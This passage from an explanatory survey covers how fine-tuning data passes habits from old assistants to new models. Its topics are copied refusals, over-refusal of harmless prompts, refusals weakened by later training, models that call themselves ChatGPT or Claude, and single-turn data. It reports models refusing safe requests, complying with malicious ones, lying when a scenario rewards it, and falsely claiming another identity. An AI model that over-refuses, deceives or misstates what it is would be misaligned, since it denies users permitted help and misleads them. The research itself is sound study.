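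Without the refusals, 44 of the first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. The researchers also trained a smaller model to score harmfulness from 0 to 4. The scores began to fall with 100 refusals and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. With 500, or about 2.4% of the data, the average score on malicious instructions was 1.22, compared with 1.65 for MPT-7B-chat. General ability hardly changed. The win rate on part of AlpacaEval was 30.2% without refusals and between 30.8% and 34.2% with them, and the differences were within the margin of error.

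The drawback was over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested for it with 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. The model trained on all 2,000 refusals treated more than half of them as dangerous, even though refusals made up only 9% of its training examples. The researchers suspect that the data had too few safe questions of this kind for the model to learn the difference.

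The form of the requests mattered too. When the researchers trained on the original questions instead of the rewritten instructions, the model complied with malicious instructions more often. So the form of the request that a developer pairs with an old refusal can affect when the new model refuses, even if the text of the refusal stays the same.

These results are from 2023, and the harmfulness scorer wrongly gave high scores to helpful answers to ordinary requests. It had been trained only on attempts to provoke harm. A second scorer, also trained on harmless examples, showed the same safety pattern, so this flaw probably doesn't account for the main result.

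### Why the opening sentence matters

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used Bianchi and colleagues' data to find out which part of a refusal causes over-refusal. They had a language model rearrange each safety reply into a short refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by the reasons, then make versions that kept, moved, replaced or removed the statement. They combined 256 of the safety examples with 1,024 from Alpaca and fine-tuned four newer base models on the mix.

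The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns give the share of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones that the model answered properly, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts it complied with.

| Safety replies in the training data | XSTest, harmless (%) | OKTest, harmless (%) | MaliciousInstruct, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 |
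| Refusal statement only | 48 | 44 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 46 | 4 |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then reasons | 55 | 55 | 2 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80 | 72 | 5 |

Removing the statement raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests rose by four percentage points on the MaliciousInstruct test and did not rise on AdvBench. On four sets of harder prompts, many designed to get around safety training, the model trained on reasons alone complied about as often as the one trained on full refusals (20% versus 21%). Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. A reply that gives only reasons can still decline a request. When asked how to blow up a house, the model warned that doing so was illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions.

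The most informative case is the polite greeting "Thank you for asking!", which was nearly as bad as an apology even though it has nothing to do with safety. One likely explanation is that the greeting appeared only in the safety examples, so the model could reduce its loss by deciding at the first word of its reply whether a request belonged with them. A word like "kill" is an easy basis for that decision. In line with this, the model trained on full refusals was more certain of its first word than the one trained on reasons alone. Moving the statement to the end of the reply raised the XSTest figure from 39% to 60%.

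Kim and Kim also tested whether the model ties refusals to particular words. They added the statement only to training examples with one chosen keyword, such as "drug" or "steal", and gave reasons alone for the rest. In each case, the model answered fewer harmless questions containing that keyword. With "shoot", the share it answered fell from 88% to 72%. With "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the keyword was any of the other four, so most of that drop wasn't specific to the word. There were only 50 questions per keyword, so the smallest drop, from 82% to 76% for "kill", is a difference of three answers.

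Only the replies differed between these models, so the results are good evidence that stock phrases themselves cause over-refusal. They also suggest that curators have been right to worry about stock openings, though deleting the whole example also removes the useful reasons it contains.

### Losing refusals to harmless data

Old instruction data can also weaken refusals, even when none of it is harmful. This can happen when a developer takes a finished assistant that already declines dangerous requests and fine-tunes it on ordinary instructions like those in Alpaca or Dolly. One possible reason is that almost every reply in these datasets starts answering at once, so training the model to predict them makes that kind of opening more probable in general. A base model has few refusals to lose, so this is mainly a problem for developers who start from someone else's assistant.

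Some figures in *Tulu 3* are consistent with this kind of loss, although they don't isolate it. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, scored 69.0 on Ai2's average of six safety tests, compared with 76.5 for the original. Ai2's own 8B model scored 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after preference tuning and 85.5 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. None of these later stages used only Alpaca-like data, and the preference tuning even included safety prompts. Still, the figures show that a safety score measured after one stage may no longer hold after the next.

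### Estimating the effect of each training pair

Dose experiments measure the effect of hundreds of refusals at once. Habibi and colleagues introduced Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution (SMDA) in 2026 to estimate the effect of a single training pair. The method first fits a simple, readable rule that predicts when a model will refuse, then calculates how training on the pair would change that rule.

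The rule's inputs come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Habibi and colleagues applied one to the tenth layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Of its 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. A language model gave each feature a short label, such as "violent / sadistic scene requests".

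They then ran the model on several thousand prompts. For each prompt they recorded the activity of the 75 features, which form a row of the matrix $X$, and the logarithm of the probability that the model would reply "I can't", which is an entry in $Y$. The rule is a list of weights $W$, one per feature, fitted by ridge regression:

$$W = U^{-1}X^{\top}Y, \qquad U = X^{\top}X + \lambda I$$

This is ordinary least squares with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that keeps the weights small. The predicted log-probability of a refusal is the weighted sum of the features' activities.

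To assess a training pair, they simulated one small training step on it and ran the prompts again. The step can change how active the features are ($\Delta X$), how likely the model is to refuse ($\Delta Y$), or both. The resulting change in the rule is approximately

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\left(\Delta X^{\top}Y + X^{\top}\Delta Y - \Delta U\,W\right)$$

where $\Delta U = \Delta X^{\top}X + X^{\top}\Delta X$.

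An example with one feature and two prompts shows both routes. Suppose the feature's activity is 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, the log-probability of refusing is −10 on both, and $\lambda$ is 5. The weight is then (−10 − 20)/(1 + 4 + 5), or −3. If a training step raises the second log-probability to −8, the exact weight becomes −2.6, so the feature counts less against refusing. If the step instead lowers the feature's activity on the second prompt to 1, the weight becomes −20/7, or about −2.86, even though the model is no more likely to refuse.

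Habibi and colleagues analyzed 200 pairs: 100 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, each prefixed with "I can't provide this.", and 100 ordinary answers from Alpaca. Many pairs had side effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog increased the weight on violent scenes, as one would hope, but it also increased the weight on describing religious and ethnic groups and reduced the weight on copyright requests. A refusal to answer a question about sexual anatomy had its most unusual effect on a feature for general harmless questions, so training on it might make the model more reluctant to answer ordinary requests.

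However, the rule only roughly predicts the assistant's refusals. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions were 69.6% accurate, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been 68.0% accurate. Its margin over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it was 63.9% accurate against 50%.

Its weights are also hard to interpret. The rule has no constant term, log-probabilities are never positive, and feature activities are never negative, so many weights have to be negative just to bring the predictions down to the right level, around −28. In the example above, the weight was −3 even though the feature had no bearing on which prompt the model would refuse. A large negative weight therefore doesn't by itself show a gap in the model's safety training, which is partly how Habibi and colleagues interpret the many they found. There is separate evidence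 of a gap for the feature concerning religious and ethnic groups, since the model refused only 32% of the 50 prompts on which the feature was most active, compared with 42.9% overall.

As a practical test, they retrained the model without the pairs that SMDA flagged. In one version they used a numerical criterion to choose which pairs to drop, and in another a person reviewed the flagged pairs first. A language model then judged the replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The refusal counts below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

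| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5 |
| Flagged pairs removed automatically | 96 | 36 | 80.0 |
| Flagged pairs removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0 |

Training a much newer model on just 100 refusals raised over-refusal from 4% to 38%, which confirms Bianchi and colleagues' warning. All 100 refusals opened with the same sentence, and Kim and Kim's results suggest that this repetition made the over-refusal worse.

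Automatic removal raised the number of correct outcomes only from 159 to 160 out of 200. Human review helped more, but the model was still slightly less accurate overall than before any fine-tuning. Habibi and colleagues point out that they didn't compare this with removing the same number of pairs at random, so part of the gain may come from having fewer refusals in the data. They also ran the experiment only once, and the prompts used to choose the pairs overlapped with those used to test the result. For now, SMDA looks more useful for choosing which examples a person should check than for filtering data by itself. SMDA also estimates how a pair would affect a future training step, so it can't identify which old example led an existing assistant to refuse.

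### The dispute over filtering

One reason to delete copied refusals is that they impose another company's policy. OpenAI decided what ChatGPT would decline with its own users, products and legal risks in mind. A developer of a tool for novelists or security researchers might decide differently, and even a refusal on legal grounds depends on which country's law applies. The copied policy is also incomplete, because the new model is trained only on the cases that users happened to share. Replicate's *zephyr 7b beta*, a hosting company's page for the finished Zephyr model, adds a practical reason. It reports that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" made the model more helpful and raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

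The same page warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text when prompted to, and recommends it only for education and research. This risk is the main argument for keeping copied refusals, which were the only safety training many early open assistants had. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT inherited some of ChatGPT's safeguards. They also tested Guanaco, a model trained on OpenAssistant data, and counted 24 unsafe replies to 50 malicious instructions, against 44 for the Alpaca model, though Guanaco also had a different system prompt, which may have helped. A developer who deletes such refusals without replacing them may be removing the model's only safety training, perhaps without noticing.

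Developers can avoid the choice by removing the copied refusals and writing new ones to their own policy. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes this approach, and Ai2 did something similar for Tülu 3, where about 12% of the SFT prompts concern safety or requests the model should not simply comply with. After SFT, the 8B model scored 93.1 on the safety average, compared with 75.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The comparison somewhat overstates Tülu 3's advantage, because some of its safety data resembled the tests so closely that Ai2 had to remove overlapping items. Even so, a developer with the resources to write new refusals would probably gain little by keeping ChatGPT's. Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred examples can improve safety substantially.

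Newly written refusals can still repeat an older assistant's phrasing. Bianchi and colleagues chose their own requests but had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the replies, and their published examples include "As an AI language model". A developer who does the same can choose which requests the assistant declines, but the assistant will learn to decline them in the older model's style. Kim and Kim's results suggest replacing the stock opening with reasons that name the requested act, and testing the finished model on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

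## Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

A model shows identity confusion when it says it is a different model or comes from a different company. Users notice this more easily than most inherited habits, and some take it as proof of copying. Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to tell a user that OpenAI had developed it, and when asked for its API, it gave a link to OpenAI's. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed widely used training data that happened to contain such links.

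*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of the problem, opens with Spark's case. The researchers asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its name, creator, ties to other companies and so on. Seven models, or about 26%, gave at least one confused answer, though the paper's text and tables disagree slightly on the counts. Naming the wrong creator made up 63% of the confusion. Models hardly ever got their own name wrong, perhaps because developers had already dealt with that question, the most notorious one. By then, Spark answered every question about its identity with the same short self-introduction.

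Li and colleagues also checked whether the confused models were copies. They gave the models the same prompts, counted how often each part of speech appeared in the replies, and measured the distance between these profiles. Two sizes of GPT-2 had very similar profiles, as expected of related models. Some models from different companies also had similar profiles on one set of prompts, but not on others. The researchers concluded that the confused models were distinct, and that the confusion came from hallucination (a model's tendency to make up plausible falsehoods) rather than copying.

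The check is reasonable evidence against rebranding, where a company sells access to someone else's model under its own name, but it can't rule out recycled training data. If a company trained its own base model and then fine-tuned it partly on ChatGPT's replies, the model could have a distinct profile and still have learned ChatGPT's name. Calling the answer a hallucination doesn't explain much, because it leaves open why the made-up name is so often a famous one.

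### How often it happens

Li and colleagues stopped questioning a model at its first confused answer, so their 26% is the share of models that gave at least one. That share depends heavily on the number of questions. A model that gives a wrong name in 1% of its answers, independently each time, has a 54% chance of doing so at least once in 77 answers and a 96% chance in 320.

*Who do LLMs self identify as* surveyed 190 models with short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but 8% of all the answers were wrong, and the median model erred in less than 1% of its answers. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a smaller survey from March 2026, also found that wrong answers were concentrated in a minority of models. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale claimed to be another model in 77% of its responses and Kimi K2.5 in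 39%, while 64 of the 102 models never did.

Other researchers have used adversarial questioning, which produces higher rates because it challenges what a model says about itself. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model explicitly claimed to be another known model. DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max did so in 25% of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. On prompts that contained no identity-related words, DeepSeek V3's rate fell to 7%, so the prompts may have suggested many of the wrong answers.

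Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 newer models in multi-turn conversations. The rate of direct false claims about their identity ranged from 0 to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. The false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Krishna and Jain describe their results as correlational. Some of their prompts invite role-play, and the language model that made all the judgments was inconsistent in separating direct claims from hedged ones.

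How a company serves a model can matter as much as how it trained it. Many services add a hidden system prompt, a message placed before the conversation that may begin by telling the model its name. Both surveys screened for hidden prompts by sending a very short message and checking whether the service reported more tokens than it should have. The March survey excluded Grok 4.1 because every available provider added hidden text. A system prompt may therefore partly explain the near-zero rate that Krishna and Jain report for a version of Grok 4.1.

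The markers of the chat format also affect what a model writes about itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found that eight open models produced more disclaimers about being an AI, and fewer statements like "I feel", with their chat template than without it. The experiment did not cover the names models give themselves, but it is a good reason to keep the template fixed when comparing models.

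### The reports about GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, users reported that two new Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, had introduced themselves as Claude. Suspicion was already high because Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

Berczi and Kim (2026), in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, tested both models alongside five others. With an empty system prompt, GLM 5.2 gave its own name in all ten runs, so the users' reports did not replicate on a direct question. Asked indirectly, it named OpenAI as its creator in 2 of 14 runs. Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs on July 17, but by July 20 it gave its own name in all ten. If the true rate were still 40%, the chance of ten correct answers in a row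 would be about 0.6%, so something had almost certainly changed. Berczi and Kim suspect a fix on Moonshot's servers. Neither they nor RedUSERS, in its news report on their test, *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026), give an explanation from Moonshot or Z.ai.

Ten runs are too few to estimate the original rate precisely, and it could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% to 69%. According to Berczi and Kim, a parallel study by Ryan Greenblatt also found that Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude, but mostly in response to one particular wording. Models from Qwen and OpenAI made no such claims in 48 samples each.

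Berczi and Kim wanted to know whether the model had picked up anything from Claude besides the name. They reasoned that a model trained on a large amount of Claude's text might have learned Claude as a separate character, and that the instruction "You are Claude" would then bring out that character. If the model had learned only the name, the instruction should change only the name. They compared phrases and punctuation in replies to scenarios that offered a reward for lying.

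| Share of replies containing each (%) | "I want to be direct with you" and similar | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 92 |
| GLM, no prompt | 12 | 28 | 11 | 54 |
| GLM as Claude | 42 | 69 | 61 | 93 |
| Kimi, no prompt | 11 | 56 | 21 | 95 |
| Kimi as Claude | 11 | 48 | 23 | 92 |

GLM's writing style changed a lot, but only partly towards Claude's. It used "I appreciate" in 61% of replies, compared with 1% for the Claude model. Berczi and Kim think GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude writes. Kimi, the model that had used Claude's name, hardly changed, and its punctuation in these scenarios was closer to GPT-5.2's. Berczi and Kim chose the phrases by hand and describe the analysis as exploratory. They also used only one Claude model in one kind of scenario, and other versions of Claude may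 punctuate differently.

Some changes that looked like Claude's influence had a more general cause. GLM lied in up to 69% of the scenarios without a system prompt and in only 22% when given Claude's identity. But Berczi and Kim found that it lied in 20 to 40% of them under every assistant identity they tried, including its own, and that a prompt containing only the date lowered the rate to 43%.

The largest effect was on politically sensitive questions about China, where GLM gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% when named Claude. Much of this increase was not specific to Claude, because describing the developer as a Western laboratory raised the figure to between 62% and 81%, while describing it as a Beijing laboratory raised it only to 27%. Changing the name had no effect on Qwen3, which repeated the official line throughout, or on Kimi, whose service blocked most of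 the questions before they reached the model.

### Where a wrong name comes from

Accusers usually assume that the developer trained the model on answers from another assistant, the teacher, and that some of those answers gave the teacher's name. If so, the model should give that name fairly consistently, however the question is worded. The name should appear, or become more common, when the developer adds the teacher's replies to the training data. The model should usually pick up some of the teacher's other habits too, because the training loss covers every token of a reply, not just the name.

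The Kimi family fits the first of these predictions well. In the survey of 190 models, 95 to 100% of the wrong names from Kimi K2, a later K2 release and K2.5 were Claude. A model that was guessing would probably vary more, as Perceptron Mk1 did. It gave a wrong name 88% of the time and spread its answers over more than a dozen identities. But Kimi K3's prose doesn't look much like Claude's, and it once named OpenAI as its creator. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi says training on Claude's output is clearly part of the model's story but "nothing close to the whole story". The same seems true of the name. Claude's replies could have been a modest part of a large mixture, or later training could have masked Claude's style.

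In Greenblatt's study, when Kimi K3 was given the opening words of a reply, it could complete them with the exact dated identifiers that Anthropic uses for its models in software, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Berczi and Kim report that the real Claude models never give such identifiers for themselves, so Kimi can't have learned them from Claude's ordinary self-introductions. The identifiers appear in the records of requests to Anthropic's service, which a company collecting Claude's replies would have, but programmers also put them in public code.

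The second possible source is pretraining text. Since late 2022 people have posted many conversations with ChatGPT and articles about it, so a base model learns that text written as an AI assistant often mentions OpenAI. This can happen even if the developer never deliberately collected another assistant's replies. If pretraining text is the source, base models should give the wrong name before any fine-tuning, and the wrong names should be the ones most common in such text. Those names should vary by year and language, and even the best-known companies' models should sometimes make the mistake.

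Lee and colleagues tested five base models and their finished versions. The three Qwen2.5 base models falsely claimed another identity in 17 to 21% of attempts, and the finished versions did so in 0.1% or less. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from base to finished version, from 16.0% to 6.9% at 8 billion parameters and from 28.8% to 8.2% at 70 billion. Lee and colleagues interpret the higher rates as more "distillation" in base models, but they also mention a simpler explanation, that base models learn the names from the public internet.

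This is the best evidence for the pretraining explanation, but it isn't a clean test. Lee and colleagues note that a Qwen2.5 base model can hold a normal conversation when given a chat template. Its developers may have mixed some chat data into pretraining, in which case recycled replies could have reached the base model too.

The surveys support the pretraining account in other ways. In *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a Claude model called itself Alibaba's Qwen when asked in Chinese and DeepSeek-V3 when asked in Russian. This is probably because text about AI assistants in those languages mentions Qwen and DeepSeek more often, rather than because Anthropic trained Claude on DeepSeek's replies. An OpenAI model, asked in French what to call it, answered "Google Assistant".

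*Know Thyself?* (2025) found a similar bias towards famous names when models were asked which model had written a text. They mostly answered GPT or Claude, and their reasoning often connected those families with advanced, high-quality writing. So the frequent appearance of Anthropic and OpenAI in Krishna and Jain's results isn't strong evidence about who trained on whose output, because the same two names would come up if the models were only guessing.

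The third explanation is a lack of identity data: the developer gave the model too few examples of the right answer to displace a wrong name, wherever that name came from. If so, errors should cluster where those examples are missing, and a modest amount of new data should remove them. Qwen2.5 models never gave a wrong name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish, which would fit if Alibaba wrote its identity examples mainly in Chinese. In Krishna and Jain's test, the error rate fell from 61% to 11% between one version of Kimi and the next, and from 74% to 14% between versions of Qwen. They suspect stronger identity training but could not confirm it.

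Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they thought they were. They named the right family but not the right tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version. Pretraining text can supply the family name because it describes earlier models in the family, but developers collect it before the new model exists. When given access to the web and tools for testing their own abilities, the models mostly looked for their knowledge cutoff date and assumed that they were a model released after it.

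These results also make it less surprising that a model can mistake itself for an older one from the same company. Li and colleagues list a report of GPT-4 identifying itself as GPT-3. The main evidence available to GPT-4 about its identity would have been replies from OpenAI's older models, or articles about those models.

A model probably picks up the wrong name, whether from pretraining text or recycled replies, only when its training lacks identity data. For most models, pretraining text and thin identity training are enough to explain the survey results. Kimi's consistent tendency to call itself Claude is harder to explain that way, and together with Anthropic's accusation, it makes recycled replies a likely contributor.

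An ablation could settle the question for at least Ai2's OLMo Instruct models, which consistently called themselves ChatGPT in the survey of 190 models and whose training data is public. A team could count statements like "I am ChatGPT" in the pretraining text and in the SFT replies, then retrain the assistant without the ones in the SFT replies. If it still claimed to be ChatGPT as often as before, the name would have come from somewhere else, most likely the base model.

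### Correcting the name

The obvious remedy is to filter names out of the replies before training, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3. A commenter on Berczi and Kim's post points out that a developer could also automatically replace "Claude" with its own model's name. This takes little work, but careless replacement would turn Claude Monet into Kimi Monet and attribute another company's history to the new model. Deleting every reply that mentions OpenAI also removes correct answers to questions about the company. Neither filtering nor replacement changes the pretraining text, so a model trained without any recycled self-introductions can still call itself ChatGPT.

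Identity examples address both sources because they teach the model the right answer instead of only removing wrong ones. Ai2 wrote 24 of these examples by hand for Tülu 3 and repeated each ten times. The resulting 240 examples made up about 0.03% of the SFT mixture.

So few examples can have an effect because a base model gives the right name a very low probability. If, for example, the new assistant's name has a probability of 0.001 after the words "I am", the loss on that token is 6.9. This is far higher than the loss on an ordinary word, so training on the name changes the weights more. Lee and colleagues' finished Qwen2.5 models show how complete the correction can be, although fine-tuning also changed much else about them.

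Although Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was trained heavily on GPT output, it did not do worst in Lee and colleagues' test. Most of its answers credited Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, and the researchers infer that its developers had deliberately curated data about its identity. The test also did not count a claim of joint development as a false identity, which helped Phi-4's result.

Training a model to reject one name may not stop it from accepting another. RedUSERS reports that when a system prompt gave Google's Gemma 3 another model's name, it refused to be ChatGPT every time but agreed to be Claude every time. Qwen3 accepted ChatGPT's name in 2 of 10 runs and Claude's in all 10. Berczi and Kim think that developers have trained their models not to claim to be ChatGPT, after years of complaints. If so, a model's willingness to be Claude is weak evidence that it was trained on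 Claude's replies, since it may only mean that nobody had trained it to reject that name yet. Greenblatt's study found that when Kimi K3's reasoning mentioned a company to avoid claiming as its creator, it named OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic.

The remaining option is to state the name in the system prompt. This requires no training, and the prompt can include the exact version. Chat products normally supply the details that Variengien found missing in this way. Models mostly comply with such prompts. In Berczi and Kim's test, 29 of 38 combinations of model and borrowed identity had the model adopt the identity at least 90% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed to be Kimi in all ten runs. But the correction works only while the prompt is present, and a programmer who uses the model directly may omit it or write a different one. Stating an identity can also affect more than the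 name, as GLM's answers about China show, so a developer should test the model with the identity prompt that users will get.

### Why a correct name proves little about other habits

Identity examples in the training data are replies to questions about identity. They don't train the model on requests for recipes or proofs, so they should do little to change how it answers those. A system prompt does not change the weights. If Moonshot did correct Kimi K3's name on its servers between July 17 and July 20, the model presumably kept whatever else it had learned from Claude.

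Lee and colleagues measured similarity as well as identity. A language model rated how similar each assistant's replies were to GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another version of GPT-4o scored 4.24.

| Model | False identity claims | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.2% | 3.63 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 25% | 4.10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.0% | 4.14 |
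| Qwen-Max | 25% | 4.17 |

Qwen-Max claimed a false identity in a quarter of attempts and Qwen2.5 72B never did, but Qwen2.5 72B's replies were almost as close to GPT-4o's. Llama sometimes gave a wrong name, yet its replies were the least similar to GPT-4o's of the twelve models compared. On mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 4.40 for similarity to GPT-4o, higher than the other version of GPT-4o, which scored 4.31. Similar replies don't prove that one model learned from another, especially in mathematics, where good solutions tend to look alike. Still, the table shows that a developer can correct the name a model gives and leave it writing very much like GPT-4o.

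The reverse also happens, as when Kimi K3 called itself Claude but showed little of Claude's style. An auditor looking for inherited habits therefore has to measure each one separately, with and without the identity prompt. Even that may not be enough, because a student model can acquire some of its teacher's traits from data in which no reader could see them.

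## Single-turn training data and weak multi-turn conversation

The habits described so far pass to a new model through the wording of old replies. If models also inherit a weakness in multi-turn conversation, it comes from what the old data leaves out. In Alpaca, Dolly and FLAN, for example, each example contains only one reply.

An early experiment suggested that training only on single-turn examples weakens multi-turn conversation, and that the problem is easy to fix. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 single-turn examples, then held ten live conversations with it and graded each reply as fail, pass or excellent. The model could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow an instruction within three exchanges. In one conversation, the user asked where it would go first in a time machine, then asked for the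 answer as a fictional essay, and later for a rewrite that described the Moon landing. All three replies opened with almost the same sentence.

The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, adapted another 20 from comment threads on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and trained a new copy of LLaMA on all 1,030 examples. In ten more conversations based on the same prompts, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46.

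This comparison is close to an ablation, since the base model and training recipe stayed the same, and a fall from 15 failures to 1 is unlikely to be chance. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers held and graded the conversations themselves, and a good early reply in a live conversation makes later messages easier to answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that LLaMA had learned to converse in pretraining and that the 30 dialogues only brought out this ability. That seems right, because 30 examples are too few to teach much from scratch. The result also suggests that single-turn data need not leave a lasting weakness if the mixture includes some conversations.

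### The same request, alone and in conversation

Developers of open models still train mostly on single exchanges. Ordinary conversation benchmarks don't show how much this harms multi-turn performance, because a low score may mean that the model handles conversation badly or just that the requests are hard. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models the same request twice, once alone and once as the last message of a conversation.

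The requests come from AlpacaEval. For each one, the researchers generated up to seven earlier user messages on related subjects and had GPT-4 Turbo answer them. In one item, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports, then asks for a commentator's description of the final seconds of a championship game. The last request makes sense by itself, so a model can ignore the earlier exchange and still answer well. The model being tested writes only the final reply, so its own earlier mistakes can't affect that reply.

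GPT-4.1 then judges the final reply in two ways. The Self score is the share of comparisons in which the final reply beats the same model's reply to the request alone. A score of 50% means the conversation did no harm. The Absolute score is a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's reply to the request alone, and is directly comparable with the tested model's ordinary AlpacaEval score.

| Model | Self score (%) | Absolute score (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
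|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9 | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | 52.4 | 60.1 |

The two Olmo models, whose training data is public and mostly single-turn, did worse in conversation on both measures, as one would expect if single-turn data were the cause. But GPT-5 Chat's Self score was hardly better. Its training data is unknown, though OpenAI, which has a large chat product, presumably used plenty of conversations. Either conversational data isn't enough to close the gap, or a low Self score can have other causes.

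Reply length is one possible explanation. The Self score doesn't correct for length, and judges tend to prefer longer replies. Llama 3.1 8B's replies in conversation usually lost to the ones it gave alone, but they scored slightly better on the length-corrected measure. This could happen if its replies in conversation were shorter but no worse. A model might well shorten its reply to match the earlier ones, which GPT-4 Turbo had written. When the researchers replaced those with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the Self scores of several Olmo versions changed by two points or less. The quality of the earlier replies therefore seems to matter little, but it would still be worth comparing reply lengths.

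### Adding conversations to Olmo 3

Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of training data directly. They took real user requests from the WildChat part of Olmo 3's data and had GPT-4.1 write related questions or paraphrases for each. They put these before the original request to make a conversation of two to eight user messages, and had GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B write the replies. For some experiments they mixed in self-talk, in which a language model plays both the user and the assistant.

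They then gave the finished SFT version of Olmo 3 7B further SFT on the conversations. Separately, they used the conversations to make pairs of better and worse replies, which they added to Olmo 3's full preference-tuning data. In the table below, IFEval is a test of following precise instructions, and "Mixed" means stacked conversations and self-talk together.

| Data added | Self | Absolute | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
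|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: none | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT: 10,000 stacked | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT: 10,000 mixed | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| SFT: 10,000 mixed, cut to two turns | 43.5 | 20.7 | 22.7 | 76.3 | 62.2 |
| SFT: 10,000 mixed, cut to one turn | 40.2 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| Preference tuning: none | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
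| Preference tuning: 10,000 mixed | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| Preference tuning: 10,000 mixed, cut to one turn | 38.9 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
| Preference tuning: 20,000 mixed | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

With 10,000 stacked conversations in SFT, the Self score rose from 30.1 to 42.9, while the AlpacaEval score barely changed. The gain seems specific to conversation, because the model answers single requests about as well as before, but its performance drops less when they come late in a conversation.

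The versions cut to one turn keep only one user message and one reply from each new example. The SFT version still raised the Self score to 40.2, a gain of 10.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the uncut data. AlpacaEval again barely moved, so a flat AlpacaEval score doesn't show that multi-turn conversations caused the gain. Most of the gain came from something else in the new data, perhaps the ordinary chat requests or the replies written by strong models.

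The Absolute score is better evidence that turn structure matters. In SFT it rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with one turn and to 20.7 with two, so about a third of the gain depended on having a second turn. Conversations of up to eight turns did no better than two, although they contained much more text. Like LIMA, Olmo 3 seems to have needed some examples of a second turn, but not long ones. (Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

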